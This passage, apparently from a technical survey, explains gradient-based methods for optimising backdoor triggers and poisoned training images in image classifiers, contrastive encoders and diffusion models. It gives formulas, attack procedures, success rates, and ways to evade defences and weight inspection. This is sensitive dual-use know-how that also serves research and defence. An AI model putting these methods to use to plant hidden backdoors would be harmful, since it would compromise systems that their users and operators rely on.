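# Optimising backdoor triggers by gradient methods in classifiers, contrastive models and diffusion models

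## What a backdoor trigger is and which parts of an attack can be optimised

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The target is the output the attacker wants from triggered inputs. On other inputs the model performs about as well as a model without a backdoor, so the usual test of accuracy on held-back ordinary examples does not reveal it. Researchers drew or picked the first triggers by hand in 2017. Later attacks use gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, to compute the trigger or the altered training images that plant the backdoor. Gradient descent expresses the error as a single number, the loss, works out which way to change each adjustable quantity to lower the loss, and moves each one a small step that way.

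### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example is a traffic-sign detector. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a network that sorts US signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They pasted a small picture, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of stop signs from the training data, relabelled those copies "speed limit", and trained the network on the mixture. The trained network classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed limits when the trigger was a yellow square, 94.2% when it was a picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a flower. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the attack. For the model trained with the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed.

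The attack works because training fits patterns that lower the error, whether or not an attacker planted them. In the poisoned data, a stop sign with a yellow square is always labelled "speed limit", so the network learns that rule along with the genuine ones. Gu and colleagues traced the rule to groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the sign detector that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

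A sticker is easy to spot in a training set. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the pattern thinly over the whole image instead, an attack now known as Blended. For a clean image $x$, a pattern $k$ and a blend ratio $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the poisoned image is

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,k.$$

The same formula covers the sticker if $\alpha$ can vary from pixel to pixel, as in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020). For the sticker, $\alpha$ is 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere. Many later attacks add a pattern, $x' = x + \delta$, and gradient descent adjusts $\delta$.

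Chen and colleagues attacked a face-recognition system by blending a pattern of random noise into 115 training photographs at a ratio of 0.2 and labelling them all as one person. The attack succeeded 97.43% of the time when the pattern was blended at a ratio of 0.5 at test time, but only 53.74% of the time when the test ratio was also 0.2. A faint trigger helps the attacker avoid detection during training, but the attack succeeds much less often if the trigger must also be faint at test time.

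Fixed triggers are also brittle. When Li, Zhai and colleagues moved a 3×3-pixel patch by two or three pixels at test time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, its success rate dropped from 100% to below 50%. Flipping each image before classifying it cut the BadNets success rate to about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The same paper shows that an attacker can regain most of the robustness by randomly shifting and scaling the poisoned images during training.

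### Counting poison and success

The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, but papers differ on which data they count. Gu and colleagues measured it against the whole training set, and reported that their attack on handwritten digits worked even when only 10% of that set carried the trigger. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) measures it against the target class alone. The choice can change the figure greatly. For example, Chen and colleagues' 115 photographs are about 0.02% of some 600,000 images. Those images show 1,283 people, with an average of about 470 images each, so the same photographs would make up roughly a fifth of all the images labelled as an average person.

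The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that give the target output. Li, Zhai and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to the target class. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), a work on detecting backdoors, includes them and notes that the difference is small when the ASR is near 100%. The difference matters more when the ASR is low. For example, with ten equally common classes, a trigger that has no effect on a perfect classifier scores 0% if these images are excluded and 10% if they are included.

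How many examples an attacker must poison depends heavily on whether their labels look correct. The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack, since anyone who looks at the poisoned examples can see stop signs labelled as speed limits. In a clean-label attack the labels look correct to a human, so the attacker can alter only pictures that do show speed-limit signs. This removes most of the pressure to learn the trigger, because the network can classify those pictures from the sign itself. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports that an early clean-label attack with a fixed pattern had to alter more than 30% of the target class to work at all, and more than 40% to work well. Much of the interest in optimisation comes from trying to reduce that percentage.

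### What the attacker can reach

The weakest attacker can only add examples to a dataset on which others will train, and sees neither the victim's model nor the rest of the data. Chen and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker. The attacker has no gradients from the victim's model, so must compute them on a separately trained surrogate model and hope that the result transfers. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, it transfers better when the surrogate is about as complex as the victim's model.

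An attacker can do more when the victim fine-tunes a public pretrained network, because the attacker can download the same network and compute exact gradients through it. This advantage lasts as long as the victim keeps the pretrained layers fixed. Cinà and colleagues note that attacks built on fixed features can fail completely once training updates those layers too.

The strongest attacker controls training. BadNets assumes a user who outsources training to a company and checks only the returned model's accuracy, so the company can change the data, labels, training settings and weights. Gu and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which the user downloads a backdoored US traffic sign detector and retrains its final layers on Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, compared with 70.2% on triggered signs for an honestly trained network.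 The backdoor survived retraining, but it lowered accuracy on triggered signs instead of making the network predict a chosen class.

Researchers use the usual names for these levels inconsistently. Chen and colleagues call their setting black-box, but Li, Ma and colleagues classify the same attack as grey-box and reserve "black-box" for attackers who tamper with training code or a running program's memory.

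### What a gradient can change

The **trigger** is the most obvious part to optimise. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), another survey, credits the first attempt to Liu and colleagues, who shaped the pattern to activate chosen neurons in a trained network as strongly as possible, then retrained the network to connect those neurons with the target. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a platform for comparing attacks, ran BadNets with a fixed trigger, a trigger optimised beforehand, and a trigger optimised together with the model. When the trigger was 90% transparent, joint optimisation raised the ASR by over 60% compared with the fixed trigger. The benefit was greatest for faint triggers, which makes sense because a clearly visible trigger already succeeds nearly every time.

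An attacker can optimise **the poisoned images** and keep the trigger fixed. If the trigger is a yellow square, for example, the attacker perturbs photographs of speed-limit signs so that training on them has much the same effect as training on mislabelled stop signs with yellow squares.

**A network that generates triggers** can replace a single pattern. Li, Ma and colleagues describe one by Salem and colleagues that turns random numbers into patterns. Training backpropagates the loss through the classifier into the generator and updates both. The attacker can then generate different triggers that work in different places on the image, which makes defences that look for one pattern in one position less effective.

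**The model's weights** store the backdoor, whatever else the attacker optimises. If the attacker supplies only data, the victim's own training puts the backdoor into the weights. An attacker who controls training can optimise the weights directly, for instance by adding a loss term that falls as more triggered inputs produce the attacker's target output.

### Two meanings of "hidden"

The literature uses "hidden" for two different properties. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the trigger is a visible patch that the attacker keeps out of the training data and first shows at test time, so someone inspecting the data would find only correctly labelled images without the patch. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), the trigger is present in every poisoned example but is too faint for a person to notice, both in training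 and at test time. From here on, "hidden" means absent from the training data, and "imperceptible" means present but too faint to see.

Hidden and imperceptible triggers evade different inspections. Searching the training set for a repeated pattern won't reveal a hidden trigger, but someone checking the camera's input could see the patch. That person would miss an imperceptible trigger, though a statistical test could find its pattern in the training data. An imperceptible trigger also doesn't hide a wrong label, so a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign still looks like a mistake.

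### The bi-level problem

What the attacker would like to solve is easy to write down. Choose δ so that a model trained on data poisoned with δ gives the target output when δ appears, and the right output when it does not. In the form that Cinà and colleagues give, adapted to a trigger that is the same in training and at test:

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; L\big(V^{\delta}, \theta^{*}(\delta)\big) + L\big(V, \theta^{*}(\delta)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^{*}(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}\big(D \cup D_p^{\delta}, \theta\big).$$

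Here $D$ is the clean training data, $D_p^{\delta}$ is the set of poisoned examples and $\theta$ is the model's weights. $V$ is a set of clean images with correct labels, and $V^{\delta}$ is the same images with the trigger added and the target as their label. $\Delta$ is the set of triggers the attacker allows, for example those below a certain strength. The problem is called bi-level because the attacker's objective depends on $\theta^{*}$, the weights found by another minimisation, the training run. For a hidden trigger the structure is the same, except that $\delta$ stays fixed and the attacker optimises the perturbations of the poisoned images instead.

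*Backdoor Learning* nests the two problems the other way round, so the outer problem optimises the weights and the inner problem finds the best trigger for those weights. This formulation fits an attacker who controls training and chooses both, but not one who supplies data and must accept whatever weights the victim's training produces.

Improving δ by gradient descent requires knowing how the trained weights would shift if δ changed slightly. There are two ways to calculate this. The first uses the conditions that hold at the end of training and requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so a small network with a million weights has a trillion entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. The second treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates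 through every step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that the naive form of this would fill terabytes of storage even for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that the field uses as a toy problem.

The same paper shows that computing an exact gradient through a whole training run is now possible but takes a lot of computation. Its algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few moments of the run and recomputes the rest as needed. For a run of 1,024 steps, in the setting that uses the least memory, one gradient requires keeping on the order of 20 saved states and doing the work of about 11 training runs. A hundred steps on δ would therefore take the work of about 1,100 runs. The paper also found that gradients through ordinary training procedures are often infinite or useless, and it had to redesign the training to make them informative.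 An attacker who only supplies data cannot change the victim's training in this way. The paper's own poisoning experiment lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78% but did not plant a backdoor.

Attackers therefore take shortcuts. They either optimise the trigger against a trained model with fixed weights, or alternate between a few training steps on a surrogate model and a few optimisation steps on the trigger, without ever finishing a training run.

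### One step of projected gradient descent

Whatever the shortcut, something has to update δ and keep it within $\Delta$. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. Suppose that no pixel may change by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255, and follow three pixels of the trigger:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
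|---|---|---|---|
| Current δ | 6 | −7 | 2 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After a step of size 10 | 11 | −9 | 1 |
| After projection to [−8, 8] | 8 | −8 | 1 |

Each pixel moves against its gradient. Pixel 1 has a gradient of −0.5, so brightening it lowers the loss, and the step raises its value by 10 × 0.5 = 5. Projection then cuts the first two values back to the limit. This keeps the trigger faint but reduces the drop in loss, to a first approximation, from 3.0 to 1.3. The attacker computes the gradient by passing the error back through the model to its input, with the weights held fixed, and averages it over many images so that a single δ can be used on all of them. The attacker repeats the step until the loss stops falling.

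### Three kinds of model

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The attacker's target is one of those classes, such as "speed limit". The target's score depends smoothly on the pixels, so its gradient with respect to the trigger takes little compute. Most of the techniques were first developed for classifiers.

A contrastive encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers that describes it, without assigning a class. It learns without labels. Training takes two versions of the same photograph, cropped or recoloured differently, and makes their descriptions more similar, while making those of different photographs less similar. Someone else later trains a small classifier on the descriptions. Since the encoder's training data has no labels to falsify, the attacker tries to make the description of any triggered picture resemble that of a reference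 picture from the target class. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) does this with the alternating shortcut, updating a surrogate encoder and a trigger-generating network in turn.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. The trigger is a pattern in the starting noise, and the target is usually one fixed image. *TooBad* (2026) describes backdoor training as extending the model's range to include the target, since a clean model generates images like its training data and has almost no chance of producing the target. Some triggers give outputs closer to the target even before this training, so with a well-chosen trigger the range needs less extending. But the trigger enters at the first step and the image emerges only at the last, so computing a gradient from the final image to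 the trigger requires backpropagating through every step in between.

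## Optimising the trigger itself for image classifiers

A classifier has no such chain of steps, so an attacker can feasibly update a trigger a thousand times. Many attackers compute these updates on an ordinary trained model with frozen weights. Others train the trigger and the model together, which requires control of training.

### Shaping a patch to excite chosen neurons

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) assumed that the attacker has full access to a network's weights but no access to its training or test data. People publish trained models but usually keep the training data private, so an attacker who downloads a face-recognition network has no data to retrain it on. The attacker alters the network and republishes it for others to download.

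The attacker first chooses a region of the image, such as the outline of a logo, and picks one or a few neurons in a hidden layer that respond strongly to the pixels in that region. According to *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (2021), a suitable layer lies somewhere near the middle of the network. Gradient descent then changes the pixels inside the outline until the chosen neurons reach a high value set in advance. *TBT* (2019), which describes a later attack with a similar trigger, gives the objective as

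$$\min_{\delta}\; \big\lVert g(\delta;\hat{\theta}) - t_a \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ is the patch on an otherwise blank image, $g$ returns the values of the chosen neurons, $\hat{\theta}$ is the frozen weights that lead to them, and $t_a$ is the list of desired values. In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, recolouring an apple-shaped patch raises one neuron from 0.1 to 10. The target class does not appear in this objective. The patch only has to produce a strong internal signal, and the attacker connects that signal to the target afterwards.

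Making that connection requires training data, which the attacker generates from the network. For each person the network can recognise, the attacker starts from an average of unrelated public face photographs and adjusts the pixels until the network assigns that person a very high probability. These images rarely look like the person, but Liu and colleagues found that they work about as well as real photographs for retraining. The attacker uses each image twice, once with its own label and once with the patch and the target's label, and retrains only the layers between the chosen neurons and the output. Retraining strengthens the path from those neurons to the target and weakens other paths to it, so that faces without the patch aren't misclassified as the target.

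Liu and colleagues attacked five networks, which were built for face recognition, speech recognition, age estimation, classifying the attitude of a sentence, and driving. The altered networks gave the attacker's output on 96.58% of triggered inputs from the original datasets and 97.15% of those from other datasets. On average, they made errors on an additional 2.35% of the original test data. The attack took minutes to hours, while training such a network can take weeks or months.

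An arbitrary logo hardly worked in this setting. Liu and colleagues explain that it has a small, even effect on most neurons, so retraining must enlarge many weights to use it, which damages normal behaviour. An arbitrary yellow square worked well in BadNets, probably because Gu and colleagues had the real training data and could train the whole network on it. Liu and colleagues did not have that data, and the optimised patch makes up for its absence.

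Liu and colleagues also tried optimising the patch to raise the target class's output score directly, but this worked very poorly on triggered images. There may be no pixel values for a small patch that raise the score enough, and there are no layers after the output for the attacker to retrain.

### Universal perturbations as triggers

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained model misclassify it. Most are computed for a single image, but a universal adversarial perturbation is one pattern that works on most images. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) notes that a small set of clean images is enough to compute one. Such a pattern is an obvious candidate for a trigger, and UIBDiffusion later adapted the idea to diffusion models.

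For classifiers, Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, computed a pattern $v$ that pushes images of one class, $c$, towards a target class, $t$. Their algorithm goes through the images of class $c$ in turn. Whenever an image $x_i$ with the current pattern is not yet classified as $t$, it computes the smallest further change that would achieve this:

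$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_{r} \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad f(x_i + v + r) = t .$$

An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so the algorithm treats the boundary between the two classes as flat near the current image. If $f_t$ and $f_c$ are the two class scores and $w = \nabla f_t - \nabla f_c$ is the direction in which the target gains on the original class fastest, the step to the flat boundary is

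$$r = \frac{\lvert f_t - f_c \rvert}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w .$$

For example, if the target's score is 2 points behind and $w$ has length 4, the step has length 0.5. The algorithm adds the step to $v$, clips every pixel to the permitted range and moves on to the next image. Clipping usually leaves the pattern too weak to move images across the boundary by itself, but Liao and colleagues also relied on training. They added the pattern to images of class $c$, labelled them $t$, and trained the classifier on them.

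They tested the attack on German road signs with five pairs of classes, including one in which stop signs were to be misclassified as 110 km/h speed limits. They compared the optimised pattern with a fixed one that brightens one pixel in every 2×2 block. Both patterns could change a pixel by at most 10 levels out of 255. In the hardest setting, the attacker had no access to the victim's model or its training data, and computed the optimised pattern on a smaller surrogate network trained on other images. With 4,000 poisoned images, about 1.9% of all the training data, the optimised pattern had an ASR of 88.13% and the fixed pattern 22.02%. With 10,000 images, the figures were 91.6% and 50.85%. The optimised pattern reduced clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

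The "other images" in that setting were closer to the victim's data than a real attacker could expect. Liao and colleagues expanded the road-sign training set sixfold with rotated, scaled and shifted copies before dividing it between attacker and victim, so the two may have held altered copies of the same photographs. The poisoned images also had wrong labels, which a person checking the data could notice.

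Optimisation did not help on easier problems. On handwritten digits, the fixed pattern succeeded nearly every time with a brightness change of one level and only ten poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker had the victim's own pretrained model and data, both patterns succeeded more than 98% of the time. When Liao and colleagues blurred the test road signs slightly, the optimised pattern's success rate fell by 34.6%, while the fixed pattern's hardly changed. The blur lowered clean accuracy by about 1%, but an attacker who knows about the blurring can use blurred images as poison.

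### A clean-label trigger from a surrogate

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) kept the labels correct, which makes a fixed trigger much harder to plant. On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues had to put a fixed trigger on 70% of the target class to exceed a 90% attack success rate. Accuracy on clean images of that class then fell from 94% to about 85%, which a class-by-class check would expose. They concluded that the trigger should itself give the network strong evidence for the target class.

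The objective is

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{x \in D_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\, t\big),$$

where $f_{\text{sur}}$ is the surrogate model, $D_t$ is a set of images from the target class $t$, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to any pixel. Liao and colleagues pushed images of another class towards the target. Here every image already belongs to the target class, and $\delta$ makes the surrogate still more confident of it. Zeng and colleagues describe the result as pointing towards the inside of the class. They argue that this direction depends mostly on what the target class looks like and only slightly on the other classes in the victim's dataset, so the attacker does not need to know those classes.

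The attacker needs examples of the target class, some public images from the same general field, and a way to contribute data. For the attack on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs with no classes in common with CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it briefly on the target class. They computed $\delta$ by projected gradient descent with a limit of 16 brightness levels out of 255 and added it to a few target-class images without changing the labels. At test time they tripled it, to at most 48 levels, arguing that test images often arrive in real time and get less scrutiny than training images.

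| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of all training data | Share of target class | ASR of Narcissus | Best other clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 97.36% | 3.21% |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 | 0.024% | about 2% | 99.89% | 1.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 10% | 85.81% | 1.72% |

The last column omits two attacks that optimise the poisoned images, one of them by matching gradients, because they work on only one source class at a time. They reached at most 6%. With the same 25 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, BadNets with wrong labels reached 88.12%. The optimised trigger therefore did better than BadNets' sticker, even though its poisoned images were correctly labelled.

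The comparison is less favourable to Narcissus than it looks. The paper's headline poison rate of 0.05% is a share of the whole dataset. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 500 images, so the 50 poisoned images make up 10% of the target class. The competing attacks also ran far below their usual poison rates, which Zeng and colleagues put mostly between 5% and 20%. However, several of those attacks had training data from every class, which Narcissus did not need.

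The trigger transferred well between networks. Across nine pairings of surrogate and victim architectures on CIFAR-10, the lowest ASR was 82.05%, and the surrogate with the best test accuracy gave at least 99.5% against all three victims. A surrogate trained without the target class still gave 85.88%.

Several defences did little. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then retrains the network. The ASR started at 97.10% and never fell below 90.8% under this defence. Anti-backdoor learning sets aside training examples whose loss falls unusually low early on, because poisoned examples are often easy to fit. Of the 500 examples it set aside on CIFAR-10, only three belonged to the target class, birds, and none of those was poisoned.

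A detector that looks for fine, rapidly varying detail worked much better, catching every example with the ordinary trigger. Zeng and colleagues responded by smoothing the trigger after each optimisation step, which cut the detection rate to 58.96%. The smoothed trigger reached an ASR of 90.30%, but this took 400 poisoned images (a poison rate of 0.8%) instead of 25, and clean accuracy fell from 95.59% to 93.16%.

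According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), backdoors based on adversarial perturbations work only on digital images, because a camera does not reproduce faint pixel changes. Zeng and colleagues tried to overcome this limitation with an 8×8 patch. They optimised it over random positions, rotations and colour shifts, used it to poison 50 pictures of bullfrogs, and then showed it to a camera on a phone screen. The network classified the scene as a bullfrog, while networks poisoned with a white square or random noise did not respond to their own triggers. The evidence is a video demonstration without a success rate. The patch is also plainly visible, so the survey's claim may well still hold for faint patterns spread over a whole image.

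### Training the trigger and the model together

A trigger computed on a frozen model works only if the eventual backdoored model responds to it in much the same way. An attacker who controls training can adjust both. With a network $g_\varphi$ that generates a trigger for each image, the two goals are

$$\min_{\theta,\varphi} \sum_{(x,y)} \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x + g_\varphi(x)), t\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert g_\varphi(x)\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

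The first term keeps the classifier accurate on clean images and the second plants the backdoor, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their relative importance. LIRA, an attack by Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), treats this as a bi-level problem with the classifier's weights $\theta$ at the outer level and the trigger generator at the inner level. To avoid solving the inner problem fully after each change of weights, the attacker alternates:

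1. The generator produces a faint pattern for each image in a batch, within the limit $\epsilon$.
2. With the classifier frozen, the attacker changes $\varphi$ so that the triggered images move closer to the target class.
3. With the generator frozen, the attacker changes $\theta$ to lower both losses, on clean and triggered images.
4. After many such rounds the attacker fixes the generator for good and continues to train the classifier alone, so that it can adapt to triggers that no longer change.

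A simple example shows the benefit of training the classifier along with the trigger. Suppose the target class's score is $w\delta$, the trigger $\delta$ cannot exceed 0.1, and the image changes class when the score reaches 1. If $w$ is frozen at 2, the best trigger scores 0.2 and fails, but the same trigger succeeds if the attacker can also train $w$ up to 10. The classifier stays accurate on clean images as long as they vary little in the direction of $\delta$, and the alternating updates favour triggers in such directions. This example fits the *TrojanZoo* finding that joint optimisation helped most when the trigger was nearly transparent. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) lists LIRA among the attacks whose triggers people can hardly perceive.

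An attacker who can only poison data can also hope that training will raise $w$, but only a few examples push it up. If the attacker controls training, they can include every image both with and without its trigger, so they don't need to keep a poison rate low. They can also raise $\beta$ if the backdoor is weak, or $\alpha$ if clean accuracy suffers, and they have exact gradients throughout.

It is also practical to use a different trigger for each image when the attacker controls training. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) does this with a generator that takes the image as input. It adds a training condition that the classifier should still label an image $x$ correctly when $x$ carries the trigger made for a different image $x'$. Without this condition, the generator could produce the same pattern for all images.

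Many defences assume that all triggered images share a single pattern. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) notes that most attacks until then used one. *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) explicitly limits its defence to handcrafted, visible triggers that are the same on every image, which excludes both LIRA and input-aware triggers. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe a version of the Salem generator that takes the target class as an extra input, so that one network makes triggers for every class.

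These attacks only matter when the victim accepts a model someone else has trained. Li and colleagues point out that many organisations train models on their own premises with private data, where an outsider controls neither the training nor the data.

### Keeping the trigger faint

Most of these attacks limit the trigger's size, as measured by a norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $L_0$ norm is the number of changed pixels. A sticker has a small $L_0$ norm and a large $L_\infty$ norm, while the reverse is true of a faint pattern over the whole image.

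Which of two triggers is smaller can depend on the norm. Zeng and colleagues argue that even the tripled Narcissus trigger is smaller than existing ones. This is true in the $L_\infty$ norm, where the trigger measures 48 levels and a patch measures 255. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, counting the three colours separately. If all of them change by 48, the $L_2$ norm is about 2,660, twice the 1,325 of a black-to-white 3×3 patch. People may still notice the patch more easily, since it is concentrated in one place.

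Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, wanted a trigger that is small in both senses. They found that existing triggers were either visible or spread over too many pixels, and that simply combining existing methods did not give an effective attack. They therefore posed a bi-level problem with both limits. For a trigger added to the image, such a problem has the form

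$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^{*}(\delta)}(x+\delta),\, t\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_0 \le k,\;\; \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon ,$$

where $\theta^{*}(\delta)$ is the weights after training on the poisoned data and $k$ is the number of pixels that may change. Gao and colleagues report that their solution was effective on standard datasets and resisted existing defences.

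The three-pixel example of projected gradient descent shows why the limits do not combine easily. Clipping alone gave a trigger of 8, −8 and 1 and lowered the loss. If only one pixel may change, the nearest allowed trigger is 8, 0 and 0. By the same approximation, the loss then ends 0.2 higher than it started, because removing the change to the second pixel raises the loss more than strengthening the first lowers it. An attacker who makes a dense trigger and then deletes most of it can therefore lose what the optimisation achieved. The optimisation has to include choosing which pixels to change, but that is a yes-or-no choice for each pixel, and a gradient is only a rough guide to it.

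Limiting a trigger also weakens it. If every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image had the same influence on the loss, a trigger confined to 100 of the 3,072 values would have about 3% of the effect of one that used them all at the same brightness limit. Real gradients are uneven, so 100 well-chosen values would have a larger effect than that, but the attacker still has to compensate with a stronger backdoor, usually by adding more poison or controlling training. For Narcissus, lowering the limit on the trigger from 16 levels to 2 cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 from about 97% to 30.6%.

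An attacker can add a penalty to the loss that grows with the size of the trigger, instead of setting a hard limit. Li and colleagues describe an earlier attack that uses $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ penalties. With a penalty, the optimisation can make the trigger larger if that makes it more effective, so the trigger has no guaranteed maximum size as it would under a hard limit.

None of these norms measures how detectable a trigger is. Liao and colleagues compared image fingerprints before and after adding their pattern and found them 99.1% alike, yet slight blurring removed much of the pattern's effect. The frequency detector caught every example of the Narcissus trigger, even though the trigger was within a common limit for such attacks.

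### Would the trigger fool a clean model?

An attacker who computes a trigger on a frozen, ordinary model may only have found an adversarial perturbation. If it makes clean models misclassify images too, a high ASR does not show that the poisoning planted a backdoor. The formula for universal triggers in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* requires a small $v$ such that $f(x_i + v) = t$ for every image in a set. A pattern that met this condition on clean models in general would work without a backdoor.

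As a control, the researcher trains a second model with the same architecture, data and settings but without the poisoned examples, and measures the ASR of the same trigger on the same test images. The difference between the two models' ASRs is the contribution of the poisoning. The trigger must have its full test-time strength, which for Narcissus means the tripled version.

Liao and colleagues ran this control for their road-sign triggers, at four strengths:

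| Largest change to a pixel (out of 255) | ASR without poisoning |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 28.38% |
| 30 | 74.68% |
| 40 | 90.76% |

At strength 10, used in the main experiments, poisoned models had an ASR of around 90%, so nearly all of the effect came from the backdoor. At strength 40, the pattern achieved as high an ASR without any poisoning.

That makes the control especially important for Narcissus, whose test-time trigger reaches 48 levels. Zeng and colleagues report ASRs for a clean model of 0.44% on CIFAR-10, 0.00% on PubFig and 0.13% on Tiny-ImageNet, but do not say which trigger they applied, if any. The figures are close to what images without a trigger would give. The clean CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 4.41% of images, and if those errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, each class receives 0.49%. The same calculation gives about 0.08% for PubFig and 0.18% for Tiny-ImageNet.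 Either the trigger had no effect on clean models or these results are for images without it. Another table, for a defence, lists the ASR at a poison rate of zero as "NA".

The road-sign figures can't settle the matter, because Liao and colleagues used another dataset and computed their pattern specifically to move one class towards another. Some indirect evidence suggests that the poisoning mattered. With the trigger limited to 2 levels, or 6 if tripled as usual, Narcissus still had an ASR of 30.6%, though one would expect a universal perturbation that weak to do little by itself. But at full strength, the trigger alone could account for a sizeable part of the 97.36%.

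The distinction matters in practice because deleting poisoned data will not protect a model from a pattern that also fools clean models. Zeng and colleagues saw something similar when they tested I-BAU, a defence that alternates between computing a trigger for the model and training the model to ignore it, on a model backdoored with Narcissus. I-BAU began to produce and unlearn recognisable features of the real classes before it had removed the backdoor, and clean accuracy dropped. They concluded that their trigger was as persistent as the real features of a class. A trigger optimised to resemble those features could well fool a clean model too.

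The objection is weaker against the Trojaning Attack. Liu and colleagues optimised a patch to raise the target's score directly, without changing the model, and it performed very poorly. This is a harder test than the control would be, because that patch was designed to fool the unaltered model, whereas the actual trigger was optimised only to excite some neurons in a hidden layer. So the high success rates must come mostly from the retraining.

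Work on dataset watermarks depends on the same control. The owner of a public dataset plants a harmless backdoor in it and later tests other people's models for the backdoor, to show that they trained on the data. A trigger that also fooled clean models would implicate people who had never used the dataset. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, accordingly require a model trained only on clean data to classify triggered images by their real content. They then build this requirement into the optimisation of a second, forged trigger. Leaving out the terms that match the forged trigger's effects to the original's, their loss is

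$$\sum_{x}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x_\delta),\, y\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{backdoored}}(x_\delta),\, t\big),$$

where $x_\delta$ is the image with the forged trigger and $y$ is its correct label. The first term penalises a trigger that fools the clean model, and the second one that fails on the backdoored model. In tests on six watermarking methods, the forged triggers gave evidence at least as strong statistically as the originals, although they looked different. A backdoor can therefore respond to patterns that never appeared in training, which complicates trigger inversion, the attempt to recover a trigger from a suspect model.

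### Hiding the change to the weights

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) returns to optimising a trigger against a frozen model, in this case the encoder, the part of a classifier that turns an image into a list of numbers. The trigger shifts those numbers in a secret direction that involves only a few of them, and altered weights in the last layers make the classifier respond to this shift by predicting the target class. The method resembles the Trojaning Attack but uses a random direction instead of chosen neurons. The main change is that the attacker also adds random noise to the altered weights, so that finding the backdoor in them requires solving a statistical problem that researchers believe is computationally hard.

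Earlier attackers mostly tried to hide the trigger from people or the poison from data checks. This attack aims to evade an inspector who has all of the model's weights. However, the guarantee is relative to a clean model with the same kind of noise added, and it covers only the weights, so someone who examines incoming images could still notice the trigger.

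## Hiding the trigger by optimising the poisoned training images

An attacker can also keep the trigger fixed and apply gradient descent to the training images. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash use a small patch as the trigger, which they make by smoothly enlarging a 4×4 grid of random colours to the size they need. They optimise only the poisoned photographs, which never contain the patch.

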